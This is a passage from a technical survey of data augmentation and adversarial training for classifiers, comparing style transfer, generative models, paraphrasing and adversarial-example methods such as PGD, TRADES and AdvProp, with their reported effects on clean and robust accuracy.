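The cue-conflict test has also been criticised. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, point out that its images apply the texture to the background as well as the object, which strengthens the texture signal. The transferred texture also carries over colour and bits of outline, as *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) illustrates with marked-up examples. Finally, participants in the original study answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have biased them towards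 shape.

Burgert and colleagues removed one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. A ResNet-50 with basic training kept 80% of its original accuracy after a smoothing filter reduced texture, and 83% after they cut each image into a 3-by-3 grid and shuffled the pieces. With a 6-by-6 grid, which also breaks up local shape, it kept 28%, while a ResNet-50 with modern training kept 62% and people kept 76%.

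The experiment suppresses local shape more strongly than texture. By the team's own image measurements, the 6-by-6 shuffle leaves less than a fifth of the shape signal, while a filter with nearly the same settings as the experiment's leaves about half of the texture signal. The results are therefore better evidence that networks use local shape than that they can do without texture. The experiment also measures something different from the original cue-conflict test, which, as *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (2026) notes, shows which cue a network follows when the two disagree, not how much ordinary recognition depends on each.

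### Random styles and transfer between domains

Stylized-ImageNet contains one restyled copy of each photograph. Jackson and colleagues instead draw new random styles during training. Their network represents a style as 100 numbers, which they sample from a normal distribution fitted to the styles of a large collection of paintings, so they don't need a painting to generate each new style. A weight $\alpha$ mixes the random style with the image's own. At $\alpha = 0$ the image stays almost the same, and at $\alpha = 1$ it fully takes on the random style, so $\alpha$ sets the size of the neighbourhood.

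On STL-10, which has 500 labelled images in each of ten classes, accuracy peaked at $\alpha = 0.5$ with two unaltered images for each restyled one. Restyling added about 6% to training time. The team chose both settings by test accuracy, so the STL-10 results are slightly inflated.

The more interesting test used Office, an image dataset covering 31 kinds of office object from three sources: 2,817 product pictures from Amazon, 498 photographs from a good camera and 795 from a webcam. Networks trained on two sources and classified images from the third. The "traditional" mix in the table combines seven techniques, including flips, small rotations, zooming and colour changes.

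| Test source and network | No augmentation | Traditional | Style | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good camera, InceptionV3 | 78.9% | 89.0% | 88.2% | 95.2% |
| Good camera, VGG16 | 55.8% | 83.0% | 55.1% | 87.0% |
| Webcam, InceptionV3 | 69.5% | 73.3% | 76.7% | 88.4% |
| Webcam, VGG16 | 46.5% | 67.9% | 42.6% | 75.2% |
| Amazon, InceptionV3 | 18.3% | 16.0% | 25.4% | 28.6% |
| Amazon, VGG16 | 8.6% | 14.9% | 11.1% | 24.3% |

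Across the study's four networks, style transfer alone beat the traditional mix in only 4 of 12 comparisons, and it made VGG16 worse in two. The combination of both methods came first in all 12, beating the traditional mix by 11 points on average. Random styles therefore seem to supply variation that the traditional techniques lack, and to work best alongside them.

Some of that variation is colour. In a separate InceptionV3 experiment, randomly changing hue, saturation, contrast and brightness achieved between half and three quarters of style augmentation's gain. Style augmentation was still 3 to 4 points better on each source, presumably because it also changes texture.

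Random styles also helped a network that estimates distance from a single image. Jackson and colleagues trained it on 65,000 frames from a video game and tested it on real street scenes. Its relative error was 0.280 without augmentation, 0.266 with traditional augmentation and 0.256 with style augmentation. On ImageNet, though, style augmentation lowered accuracy, as training on stylised images had in Geirhos and colleagues' experiments. Texture is a reliable clue when the test images come from the same source as the training images, so a network trained to ignore it loses useful information.

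### Variants from a normalising flow

Style transfer varies only appearance, whereas a generative model, which learns to produce images like those in its training set, can in principle vary anything that differs between real images. A normalising flow is a generative model that converts an image into a code with as many numbers as the image and can convert the code back into exactly the same image. Training makes the codes of real images follow a bell-shaped distribution. A variant is made by encoding an image, changing the code slightly and decoding the result.

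Exact decoding matters because a variant should approach the original image as the change to its code shrinks to zero. A model with approximate decoding alters the image even when the code stays the same. Yüksel, Stich and colleagues (2021) suspected in *Semantic Perturbations with Normalizing Flows for Improved Generalization* that this was why an earlier method with approximate decoding had reduced accuracy in their CIFAR-10 tests. It scored 94.2% on the full dataset, compared with 95.2% for standard augmentation.

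Random changes to the code moved CIFAR-10 test images by an average Euclidean distance of 4.18, compared with 1.13 for a typical pixel-level attack. Yet the resulting images were more natural, with a Fréchet Inception Distance of 3.71 against 23.61 for the attack. This measure compares two sets of images using a trained network's features, and a lower score means a closer match. An ordinary ResNet-18 already classified 90.5% of these variants correctly, so standard training was enough to handle much of the neighbourhood.

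Training on the random variants gave 96.3% test accuracy on full CIFAR-10, compared with 95.9% for mixup. With 5% of the training images, it gave 70.1%, compared with 64.1% for standard augmentation and 73.4% for mixup. Searching the code for a damaging change, which is a form of adversarial training, did better still.

The small-data gains may come partly from extra images. In the FashionMNIST experiments, the team trained the flow on the full dataset and the classifier on only part of it. The paper doesn't state which images they used to train the flow for the 5% runs on CIFAR-10. If they used all 50,000, the variants carried information from 47,500 images that the comparison methods didn't have.

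The team also tried flows trained on other data. For a classifier trained on 5% of SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs, random variants from a flow trained on SVHN raised accuracy from 81.2% to 84.9%. Variants from a flow trained on CIFAR-10, which contains animals and vehicles, raised it to 90.0%. A flow can evidently be useful without modelling the classifier's own data well, and learning how photographs vary in general may be enough.

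### Edited and wholly generated images

Diffusion models, which turn random noise into an image by removing the noise step by step, can edit real photographs or generate new ones on request. Either can produce an image that doesn't match its label. *InstructMixup* (Islam, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026) limits this risk by keeping most of the original image. It finds the most eye-catching patches and uses a generative model to change their texture, lighting or style according to instructions. It adds a faint fractal pattern, rotates the main part of each patch by up to 30 degrees and blurs the rest. It then enlarges the patches and blends them into the original, which keeps its label.

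All the edits take place before training, so they add little computation to it. A separate pre-trained classifier checks each edited patch, and the program discards any that this classifier no longer assigns to the original class. Islam and colleagues report higher accuracy than nine competing methods across seven benchmarks. The filter rejects edits that ruin the object, but it also rejects correct edits that the checking classifier misclassifies, so the neighbourhood can't extend much beyond what that classifier already recognises.

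A pre-trained editor or checker also adds knowledge from its own training data. Reviewing earlier work in *Generative Data Augmentation Without External Data*, Kua and Song (2026) note that real images retrieved from a generator's pretraining data can match or beat the images it generates. They fitted each generator only to the classifier's training set to measure the value of generation itself.

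### When a generator adds information

A generator fitted to the classifier's training set can't supply facts about the world that the set lacks, because its samples depend only on that set, random numbers and the assumptions built into its design. If it memorises the images, adding its output only changes how often each image appears. If it adds random noise to each image, training on its samples is vicinal risk minimisation. If it fits one bell curve to each class, its samples carry no information beyond the mean and spread of each class, but a flexible classifier trained on thousands of these samples will learn the boundary that the bell curves imply.

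The bell curves must be roughly right for that boundary to be better than the one the classifier would have found alone. The gain comes from the generator's assumptions, and it should be largest when the classifier makes weak assumptions of its own.

Kua and Song's results, from combining four generators with four classifiers on six datasets, fit this. The table shows CIFAR-100 accuracy with one added image per real image. The score-based model is a type of diffusion model, and the variational autoencoder is an older type of generator that produced blurry images. "Traditional" means that the added images were randomly transformed copies of real images instead of generated ones.

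| Classifier and share of real data | Real images only | Variational autoencoder | Score-based model | Traditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, 20% | 51.07% | 49.00% | 55.39% | 55.56% |
| ResNet-18, 60% | 71.10% | 66.89% | 69.77% | 71.83% |
| ResNet-18, 100% | 76.66% | 72.62% | 75.85% | 76.85% |
| Vision Transformer, 100% | 58.69% | 58.97% | 63.07% | 61.29% |
| ConvNeXt-V2, 100% | 41.92% | 42.48% | 51.43% | 46.55% |

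ResNet-18, which has strong built-in assumptions about images, gained from the score-based model only when real data were scarce. The Vision Transformer, which has few such assumptions, gained 4.4 points even with all the data, and ConvNeXt-V2, the weakest classifier, gained 9.5. Part of these gains comes from longer training, since every classifier made a fixed number of passes through its data and the added images doubled the number of steps. The traditional column is the fairer comparison because its classifiers trained for the same number of steps. The score-based model beat it by 1.8 and 4.9 points for the two weaker classifiers but fell behind it for ResNet-18. Over the whole study, traditional copies achieved most of the largest gains without a trained generator.

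### Bounding the harm from generated images

Kua and Song also bound the excess risk, which is how far a classifier's expected loss lies above the lowest possible for its type. With $\alpha$ generated images per real image, $n$ real images and a loss of at most 1, the two terms that are easiest to interpret are

$$\frac{2\alpha}{1+\alpha}\, d_{\text{TV}}(P, G) + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{(1+\alpha)n}}.$$

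Here $d_{\text{TV}}$ is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the real distribution $P$ and the generator's distribution $G$ assign to the same event. The confidence level is $1-\delta$. Adding generated images raises the first term and lowers the second.

Kua and Song estimated that the distance for the score-based model on CIFAR-10 is at least 0.03. With 45,000 real images, one generated image for each and 95% confidence, this makes the first term at least 0.03, while the second falls by only 0.0024. Generated images raised the Vision Transformer's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 85.44% to 89.09%, even though the bound implies that they should do more harm than good. Kua and Song use the bound only to interpret trends. Generators with a larger estimated distance tended to help less on five of the six datasets, although the estimates and the gains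 are calculated partly from the same test errors.

Abeykoon, Muia and Goldstein (2026), in *On the Reliability of Generative Augmentation*, measure the generator's error by the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance that one would have to move the generated examples to make them match the real ones. For any fixed classifier, they prove that

$$|R_{\text{mix}}(f) - R(f)| \le \alpha L \sum_y \pi_y \varepsilon_y,$$

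where $\alpha$ is now the generated share of the mixture, $L$ is the most the loss can change per unit of distance, $\pi_y$ is the frequency of class $y$ and $\varepsilon_y$ is the generator's error on it. If half of the data are generated, $L$ is 2 and the error is 0.1 for every class, the mixture can misstate the classifier's risk by at most 0.1.

This bound limits the distortion but doesn't show whether training on the mixture produces a better classifier. It also assumes that the generated data have the same class frequencies as the real data. But Abeykoon and colleagues are mainly interested in datasets where some classes are rare, and generated examples are usually added to such datasets to change those frequencies. In their experiments, one of the two generators consistently had the lower Wasserstein distance, but this didn't reliably improve classification, and classical oversampling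 of the rare classes often did about as well.

### Rewording in text

A paraphrase is the textual counterpart of a restyled image. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in the part of *Physics of Language Models* on storing and extracting knowledge, tested the effect of paraphrasing using invented biographies of 100,000 people. Each biography gave six facts, such as the person's date of birth, university and employer. They trained a language model on the biographies, then on questions and answers about half of the people, and tested it with questions about the other half.

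When trained on a single biography per person, the model could reproduce the text almost perfectly but failed on most questions about the second half of the people. When trained on several versions of each biography, with different wording and sentence order but no added facts, it answered most of them correctly. Tests of the model's internal states suggested that with one version, it had tied each fact to the particular text that came before it, and with several, to the person's name.

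Rewording only some people's biographies also improved the model's answers about people whose biographies appeared in a single version. The model had apparently learned a general way of storing facts, much as training on the crops described in the previous section helped networks recognise rotated photographs. But the biographies came from templates, so every rewording preserved the facts. A language model that paraphrases real documents can introduce errors, which carry the same risk as a generated image with the wrong label.

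## Training experiments with adversarial examples: effects on ordinary accuracy

Most of the copies described so far come from rules or generators that do not depend on the classifier being trained. Adversarial training uses the current classifier to make each copy, searching at every step for a new change to the input that makes the classifier perform worse. The method is best known as a defence against attackers. On photographs, its effect on clean accuracy has ranged from a gain of more than one percentage point to a loss of about 15 points.

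### Searching for the worst point

The search relies on the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which shows how the loss would respond to a small change in each pixel. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the fast gradient sign method. It takes a single step in which every pixel moves by the full budget $\epsilon$, in whichever direction raises the loss:

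$$x' = x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x \ell(f(x), y)\big).$$

For a linear model under the maximum norm, this is the exact worst case. A neural network's gradient changes along the way, so one long step can end well short of the worst point. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used projected gradient descent, which takes many short steps of size $\alpha$ and recomputes the gradient after each one:

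$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\Big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x \ell(f(x^t), y)\big)\Big).$$

The projection $\Pi$ moves any pixel value outside the budget to the nearest allowed value. (The search increases the loss, so the "descent" is on its negative.) For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues allowed each colour value, which runs from 0 to 255, to change by up to 8. They started at a random point within that budget and took seven steps of size 2. A value that starts 5 above its original and moves up twice reaches 9 above, and the projection brings it back to 8.

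A gradient-based search may not find the worst point. To see how much it might miss, Mądry and colleagues restarted the search 100,000 times around each of several test images. The end points were far apart, but their losses were similar, with no extreme outliers. A much worse point could still exist, but other gradient-based searches would probably miss it too.

### Why random copies rarely find it

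If the search finds a point that the classifier gets wrong, the edge of the covered region crosses the line between that point and the training example. Training on the point pushes the edge outwards in that direction, where it was too close to the example.

Randomly changed copies seldom reveal such directions, because only a small part of a random change affects the output. In the earlier linear example with 3,072 coordinates, random noise had to be fifty-five times as long as an attack to do the same damage.

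Goodfellow and colleagues tested adversarial training on MNIST, changing each pixel by at most 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. Their network misclassified 89.4% of adversarial examples after ordinary training. After training with random noise of the same maximum size, it misclassified 86.2% or 90.4%, depending on the type of noise. After training on adversarial examples, it misclassified 17.9%.

### Training on the worst point

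Adversarial training minimises the worst-case objective by alternating between searching for a damaging version of each example in the batch, with the parameters held fixed, and taking an ordinary training step on those versions without changing them further.

Adversarial training finds the worst point near each example, then updates the parameters as if that point were fixed, although changing the parameters also moves it. Danskin's theorem, a classic result in optimisation, justifies this by showing that the slope of the worst-case loss with respect to the parameters equals the slope of the ordinary loss at the worst point. The theorem requires a smooth loss and an exact maximum, and neural networks provide neither, but Mądry and colleagues still saw the adversarial loss fall steadily during training. The main drawback is computing time. A seven-step search needs seven extra forward and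 backward passes through the network for each image, so training takes about eight times as much computation.

A linear classifier shows what the procedure does to individual examples. With the logistic loss and a margin $m$, the worst-case loss under the maximum norm is

$$\ln\left(1 + e^{-(m - \epsilon\|w\|_1)}\right),$$

where $\|w\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute weights. In the earlier example with $w = (3,4)$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, the attack lowers the margin by 0.7. An example with a margin of 5 barely notices, as its loss rises from 0.007 to 0.013. For an example with a margin of 0.4, the loss rises from 0.51 to 0.85. Goodfellow and colleagues drew attention to this difference from an ordinary penalty on the weights, which stays in force however confident the model is. They also warned that if a model already underfits, adversarial training will only make the underfitting worse.

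### Early gains and later losses

In the first experiments, Goodfellow and colleagues gave equal weight to the loss on clean digits and the loss on adversarial ones. The test error of their MNIST network fell from 0.94% to 0.84%, which is ten fewer errors on 10,000 images. A larger network overfitted without adversarial training and had an error of 1.14%. With adversarial training, its error averaged 0.782% over five runs, although these runs also used a different rule for when to stop training. Another method had already reached 0.79%.

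On harder images, adversarial training reduced ordinary accuracy instead of improving it. When Mądry and colleagues trained only on adversarial examples, clean accuracy fell slightly on MNIST, from 99.2% to 98.8%, and much further on CIFAR-10, from 95.2% to 87.3%. The CIFAR-10 network made more than two and a half times as many mistakes on ordinary photographs, but it classified 45.8% of images correctly under a 20-step attack.

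Small MNIST networks that could learn the digits well by ordinary training predicted the same class for every input under adversarial training, while larger ones could fit the adversarial examples. This agrees with the geometric result that a decision boundary that stays some distance from the data may need more pieces than one that only separates the data.

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, found that whether adversarial training raised or lowered clean accuracy depended on the amount of training data. With few examples, it improved clean accuracy, most clearly on MNIST. The advantage shrank as they added data, and eventually the adversarially trained networks became less accurate than those trained normally. On the full datasets, clean accuracy declined as the perturbation budget grew, and mixing clean images into the batches did not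 prevent the decline.

### Features that an attacker can reverse

Tsipras and colleagues explained the loss of accuracy with a simple artificial problem. Each input has one strong feature, which is $+1$ or $-1$ and matches the label 95% of the time, and many weak features, which are random noise with a slight lean towards the label. With 900 weak features, each with variance 1 and a mean of 0.1 in the direction of the label, the average has a standard deviation of 1/30, so its mean lies three standard deviations on the correct side of zero. A classifier that uses this average is right 99.9% of the time.

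An attacker who can change every feature by 0.2 can turn each weak feature's lean of 0.1 towards the correct class into an equal lean towards the wrong one. The averaging classifier is then right only 0.1% of the time. A classifier that uses the strong feature alone scores 95% with or without the attack.

No classifier can achieve both scores. In 5% of examples, the strong feature points the wrong way and the weak features point the right way. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can get at most a fifth of these examples wrong, so it must usually follow the weak features when they conflict with the strong one. An attack on an ordinary example produces the same kind of conflict, but with the strong feature right and the weak ones reversed. The classifier therefore gets the attacked example right at most a fifth of the time, and its robust accuracy is at most $0.95 \times 0.2 = 19\%$. In this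 setup, clean accuracy of $1-\delta$ limits robust accuracy to $19\delta$. More data can't raise this limit, which holds even when the distribution is known exactly.

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018) objected in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* that the attacker in this problem changes the true label. They are right, because given the full distribution, the odds are more than three million to one that a typical attacked input came from the other class. Training with the old label uses a neighbourhood that is too large for the data, so the loss of accuracy isn't surprising.

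The objection weakens the artificial problem as a model of photographs, where a change of 8 brightness levels leaves the label obvious to a person. But there is some direct evidence for the underlying idea that classifiers gain accuracy from many weak clues and that adversarial training stops them from using those clues. Tsipras and colleagues trained linear classifiers on MNIST and found that ordinary training gave weight even to pixels only faintly related to the label, while adversarial training gave them none. Ordinary training on only the strongly related pixels produced a fairly robust classifier, and adding weaker pixels raised its clean accuracy but lowered its robustness.

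### Too few examples for a harder problem

*Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2019) gives a different cause for the loss of ordinary accuracy, which can occur even when a perfectly accurate and robust model exists. In its curve-fitting example, a standard model learns a straight line from a few points, while a robust model has to learn a staircase that stays level around each point. Learning the staircase correctly between the points takes more data, so the gap in ordinary error between the two models shrinks as the training set grows.

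A small linear regression shows how correctly labelled copies can do harm. Let the true rule be $y = x_1 + 2x_3$, so the true weights are (1, 0, 2). Suppose $x_2$ has variance 10 in the data and $x_3$ has variance 1. The only training example is (1, 0, 0), with label 1. Many models fit this example, and a common choice is the one with the smallest weights, here (1, 0, 0). This model ignores $x_3$, so its expected squared error is $2^2 \times 1 = 4$.

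A slightly perturbed copy, (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), has the same true label, $0.8 + 0.2 = 1$. If we add it to the training set, fitting both points requires the last two weights to add up to 2, and the smallest weights that do so are (1, 1, 1). The model has improved on $x_3$, but it now wrongly responds to $x_2$, which varies much more, so the expected error rises from 4 to $10 + 1 = 11$.

The remedy, robust self-training, uses unlabelled data. The trainer first fits a standard model, uses it to label a large set of unlabelled inputs, and then trains the robust model on both the real and the estimated labels. In the example, $x_2$ varies a lot across the unlabelled inputs, and the standard model's labels don't depend on it. Among the weights that fit both labelled points, those whose predictions are closest to the estimated labels are about (1, 0.18, 1.82). Their expected error is 0.36, lower than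 that of either earlier model.

In *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020), the same team proved that for linear regression, robust self-training never has a higher ordinary error than the standard model and achieves the lowest possible robust error. When they tested it on CIFAR-10 with unlabelled photographs from a larger collection, it improved both ordinary and robust accuracy over plain adversarial training at every size of labelled training set. Its ordinary accuracy may still have been lower than that of standard training, since the proof covers only the linear case.

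The two explanations predict different results on large datasets. The loss of accuracy should fade as datasets grow if it comes from a shortage of data, but it is permanent if perturbations within the budget can reverse the weak clues. In the experiments of Tsipras and colleagues, adversarial training did worse relative to ordinary training as the amount of data increased. This seems to favour a permanent loss, but the experiments stop at the size of existing datasets. A gain with very little data, a loss at intermediate sizes and a recovery at very large ones would be consistent with everything above.

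### Adversarial examples on the data manifold

Stutz and colleagues tested whether the harm depends on the direction of the perturbation. They built FONTS, a dataset of the letters A to J in 1,000 typefaces, randomly shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated. A program generates each image from a short code that specifies these properties, so the data manifold is known exactly.

They first attacked ordinary classifiers by changing pixel values, then looked for the point on the manifold nearest to each adversarial example. This was almost always the original image, so the attacks had left the manifold nearly at right angles, as Khoury and Hadfield-Menell had found for networks trained on concentric circles.

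To stay on the manifold, the search can change the code $z$ instead of the pixels. If $\mathrm{dec}$ is the generator that turns a code into an image, on-manifold adversarial training minimises

$$\min_f \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{\|\zeta\|_\infty \le \eta} \ell\big(f(\mathrm{dec}(z_i + \zeta)), y_i\big),$$

where $\eta$ limits the change to the code. On FONTS, this amounts to looking for the shift, tilt or typeface that confuses the classifier most. For real datasets, where nobody knows the manifold, the team trained a separate generative model for each class. They used EMNIST (handwritten characters), Fashion-MNIST and CelebA (photographs of faces). A separate generator for each class should keep the label correct, provided that the generator is good.

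The classifiers trained on between 250 and 40,000 images. As the training set grew, test error and the success rate of on-manifold attacks both fell, and they moved closely together on FONTS and EMNIST. Stutz and colleagues conclude that on-manifold robustness is essentially the same as generalisation. A misclassified image on the manifold is a generalisation error, since it could turn up in a test set. But an attack looks for the worst image in a neighbourhood, while test error is an average over all images, so the close match is an experimental finding that doesn't follow from the definitions. The match was weaker on Fashion-MNIST, where the generators were less accurate.

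On-manifold adversarial training reduced test error substantially on FONTS, especially with few training images. The benefit was smaller on EMNIST and faded on Fashion-MNIST as the generators got worse. On Fashion-MNIST, it worked better to train on the most damaging shift, shear, scaling and rotation of each image, which needs no generator. This also worked better than applying the same kinds of transformation at random. In the flow-based experiments in the previous section, searching a flow's code for a damaging variant also worked better than sampling variants at random.

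Ordinary pixel-based adversarial training usually raised test error on FONTS and Fashion-MNIST. On FONTS, it matched standard training when given 1.5 to 2 times as many images. Stutz and colleagues argue that the network needs more data because it has to learn seemingly random noise patterns on top of the real task. This supports Raghunathan and colleagues' data-shortage explanation, at least for small synthetic images.

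### Separate normalisation layers

In *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition*, Xie, Tan and colleagues (2019) attributed the loss of ordinary accuracy from adversarial training on ImageNet to batch normalisation, which earlier studies had left alone. Batch normalisation layers, found in most image classifiers, subtract a feature's average over the current batch and divide by its standard deviation. This works well if all the images in a batch come from similar sources. If a feature averages 0 on clean images and 2 on adversarial ones, an evenly mixed batch has an average of 1, which is wrong for both.

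The AdvProp method gives the network main and auxiliary normalisation layers, with all other parameters shared. For each clean batch, the program generates adversarial copies using the auxiliary layers. It passes the clean images through the main layers and the adversarial images through the auxiliary ones, adds the two losses and updates the parameters. The auxiliary layers increase the size of a large network by only 0.5% during training and can be discarded afterwards.

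The table compares standard training with two ways of training on a mixture of clean and adversarial images. The budget was 4 brightness levels.

| ImageNet accuracy | Standard training | Mixture, shared normalisation | Mixture, separate normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.7% | 73.5% | 77.1% |
| ResNet-101 | 78.3% | 76.5% | 78.9% |
| ResNet-200 | 79.3% | 77.9% | 80.1% |
| EfficientNet-B0 (small) | 77.3% | 76.2% | 77.1% |
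| EfficientNet-B7 (large) | 84.5% | 85.1% | 85.2% |

For the ResNets, separating the normalisation turned a loss of 1.4 to 3.2 points into a gain of 0.4 to 0.8. This is strong evidence that mixing the statistics caused much of the earlier loss. But the largest EfficientNet gained 0.6 points with shared layers and only 0.1 more with separate ones, so shared normalisation isn't always harmful. Xie and colleagues suggest that a powerful enough network can learn features that suit both kinds of image. They couldn't explain why even the largest ResNet failed to do this.

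The gains were larger under distribution shift. For EfficientNet-B7, AdvProp lowered the error score on the corrupted images of ImageNet-C from 59.4 to 52.9. Accuracy rose from 37.7% to 44.7% on ImageNet-A, a set of unaltered photographs chosen because classifiers find them hard, and from 21.8% to 26.6% on stylised images. Part of the gain came from separate normalisation, since the same network with shared normalisation layers scored 56.0, 40.4% and 25.1% on the same three tests.

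AdvProp takes seven times as much computation as standard training, because each image needs five passes for the five-step attack, one for the clean copy and one for the adversarial copy. In *Fast AdvProp*, Mei, Han and colleagues (2022) found that adversarial examples need not be paired with clean ones, and that a one-step attack on about a fifth of the images is enough for some gain. They also reused the gradients from the attack to update the parameters, and shortened the training so that the total computation matched that of standard training.

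| ResNet-50 | Relative cost | ImageNet accuracy | Error score on corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 1 | 76.2% | 58.5 |
| AdvProp, five-step attack | 7 | 77.0% | 52.0 |
| AdvProp, five-step attack, shortened | 1 | 66.8% | 66.2 |
| AdvProp, one-step attack | 3 | 77.5% | 54.3 |
| Fast AdvProp | 1 | 76.5% | 56.4 |

With the same amount of training computation, adversarial examples therefore raised accuracy on ordinary photographs by 0.3 points. This is less than the 1.5 points that mixup added to a ResNet-50 on ImageNet in its longer training run, although the two studies used different baselines.

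### Object detection and text

Adversarial examples have also helped with object detection. In *Robust and Accurate Object Detection via Adversarial Learning*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2021) took classifiers that AdvProp had improved and retrained them to detect objects, but the improvement disappeared. They then used adversarial examples during the retraining itself. An object detector has one loss for naming an object and another for locating it, and attacks on the two can cancel out. They therefore attacked each loss separately and kept whichever image had the higher total loss.

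This training raised the detection score, out of 100, by 0.3 to 1.1 points on ordinary photographs, depending on the detector, by up to 3.8 points on corrupted photographs, and by up to 1.3 points on photographs from another dataset. Training on both adversarial images, each with its own normalisation layers, gave the best results on corrupted images but lowered accuracy on ordinary ones.

A word can't be changed by a tiny amount, so *FreeLB* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) perturbed the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words inside a language model. It searched for each perturbation in several gradient steps and used the parameter gradients from all of them in the training update. On GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, this raised BERT-base's score from 78.3 to 79.4 and RoBERTa-large's from 88.5 to 88.8. The perturbations helped even though they don't follow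 the data in any obvious way, since a perturbed embedding usually corresponds to no actual word.

### Bird sounds recorded in the field

The clearest recent gains come from a task whose training and test data differ by design. In *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification*, Heinrich, Rauch and colleagues (2025) trained networks on recordings that each focus on one bird, usually loud and clear. They tested the networks on continuous recordings from microphones left at seven sites, with wind, background noise and several species calling at once.

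The networks classified spectrograms, which are images of a sound's frequencies over time. The training method combined an ordinary classification loss with a penalty for giving different outputs on a spectrogram and its adversarial copy. It also perturbed the network's weights. The team tested five perturbation budgets on recordings from an eighth site and chose 0.1, for spectrograms with a standard deviation of 1.

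The score is mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well the network ranks recordings that contain a species above those that don't.

| Mean average precision | Seven-site average | Noisiest gain (PER) | Easiest site (NBP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt, ordinary training | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.68 |
| ConvNeXt, adversarial training | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.69 |
| AudioProtoPNet, ordinary training | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.68 |
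| AudioProtoPNet, adversarial training | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.68 |

Adversarial training helped most at PER, a site with heavy background noise and overlapping calls, and hardly at all at NBP, where ordinary training already did well. Heinrich and colleagues also estimated how much each site's recordings differed from the training data. Sites that differed more tended to gain more, with a rank correlation of 0.43 for this method and 0.75 for a variant that attacks the network's internal representation. With only seven sites, neither correlation is significant at the 5% level. The experiment also can't separate the effect of perturbing the spectrograms from that of perturbing the weights, because ordinary training did neither.

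The networks did not become robust at the perturbation budget used in training. A ten-step attack on the outputs with half that budget removed more than 99% of every network's performance. Clean accuracy improved even though the covered region was far smaller than the prescribed neighbourhood.

### Particle collisions with scarce data

*Shapes are not enough* (Bechtle, Flek and colleagues, 2026) studies classifiers that pick out Higgs boson events among simulated particle collisions, each described by 30 measurements. Physicists check their simulations by comparing the distribution of each measurement, and the correlations between pairs of measurements, with real data. The paper's attack keeps these distributions and correlations nearly unchanged across the whole dataset. It doesn't limit how much any single event can change, so the neighbourhood it defines isn't a small ball around each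 event.

The attack changed the classifier's answer on about 89% of events. To test whether the altered events could also help in training, the team cut the training set from about 150,000 events to 5,000, so that the classifier was clearly short of data. They trained a network on those events, applied the attack to them, and trained a new network from scratch on the originals and the altered copies together. On unaltered test events, the area under the ROC curve, a standard measure of ranking quality, rose by about one percentage point on average and improved in all ten runs.

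The only baseline was a network trained on the 5,000 originals. Adding the same number of randomly altered copies might have helped too, so the experiment shows a benefit from augmentation but not that the adversarial search was necessary. Bechtle and colleagues warn that adversarial training can lower performance on clean events when data are ample.

### Attempts to remove the trade-off

The studies that found gains mostly aimed at clean accuracy. Researchers who need robustness use larger perturbation budgets relative to the network's capacity and train more heavily on adversarial examples, and they still lose clean accuracy. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) makes the trade-off explicit by splitting robust error into natural error, the share of unaltered inputs that the classifier gets wrong, and boundary error, the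 share that it gets right but an attacker can flip. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues has a natural error of 12.7% and a boundary error of about 41.5%, for a robust error of 54.2%.

Their training method, TRADES, combines the ordinary loss on clean inputs with a penalty on the difference between the outputs for the clean and perturbed versions of each input. The penalty is a worst-case version of the consistency loss, and its weight sets the balance between the two kinds of error. The bird-sound study adapted this method.

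Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Alignment*, tried to improve clean accuracy and robustness together. They noticed that some training images lie so close to the decision boundary that a tenth of the usual perturbation budget is enough to change the model's prediction. Reducing the perturbation on these images improved clean accuracy and left robustness almost unchanged. They also added a consistency term that resembles mixup. Two augmented versions of an image are each attacked and then blended. The model is trained so that its prediction for the blend matches the blend of its predictions for the two unattacked versions.

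The table shows their results with a ResNet-18 and a perturbation budget of 8 brightness levels, averaged over three runs. Robust accuracy is the share of images the model still classifies correctly under AutoAttack, a standard combination of strong attacks.

| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, robust | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projected gradient training | 82.92% | 46.74% | 56.56% | 25.02% |
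| TRADES | 79.67% | 47.62% | 55.39% | 24.51% |
| Robust alignment | 83.69% | 47.94% | 58.53% | 25.65% |

The new method beat projected gradient training on all four measures, so the two goals don't strictly conflict. But it recovered little of the clean accuracy lost to adversarial training. With a wider network, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 87.49% to 87.54%, while the similar network of Mądry and colleagues reached 95.2% with standard training.

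### What separates gains from losses

The best budget depends on the network. AdvProp raised the accuracy of the small EfficientNet-B0 from 77.3% to 77.6% with a budget of 1 brightness level, but lowered it to 77.1% with a budget of 4. The large B7 improved from 84.5% to 85.0% with a budget of 1, 85.2% with 4 and 85.3% with 6. Earlier ImageNet experiments that found only drops in accuracy had used a budget of 16 and smaller or older networks. In the experiments of Mei and colleagues, the better attack strength depended on the test data. Training with a one-step attack gave higher accuracy on ordinary photographs than training with a five-step attack, but lower accuracy on corrupted ones.

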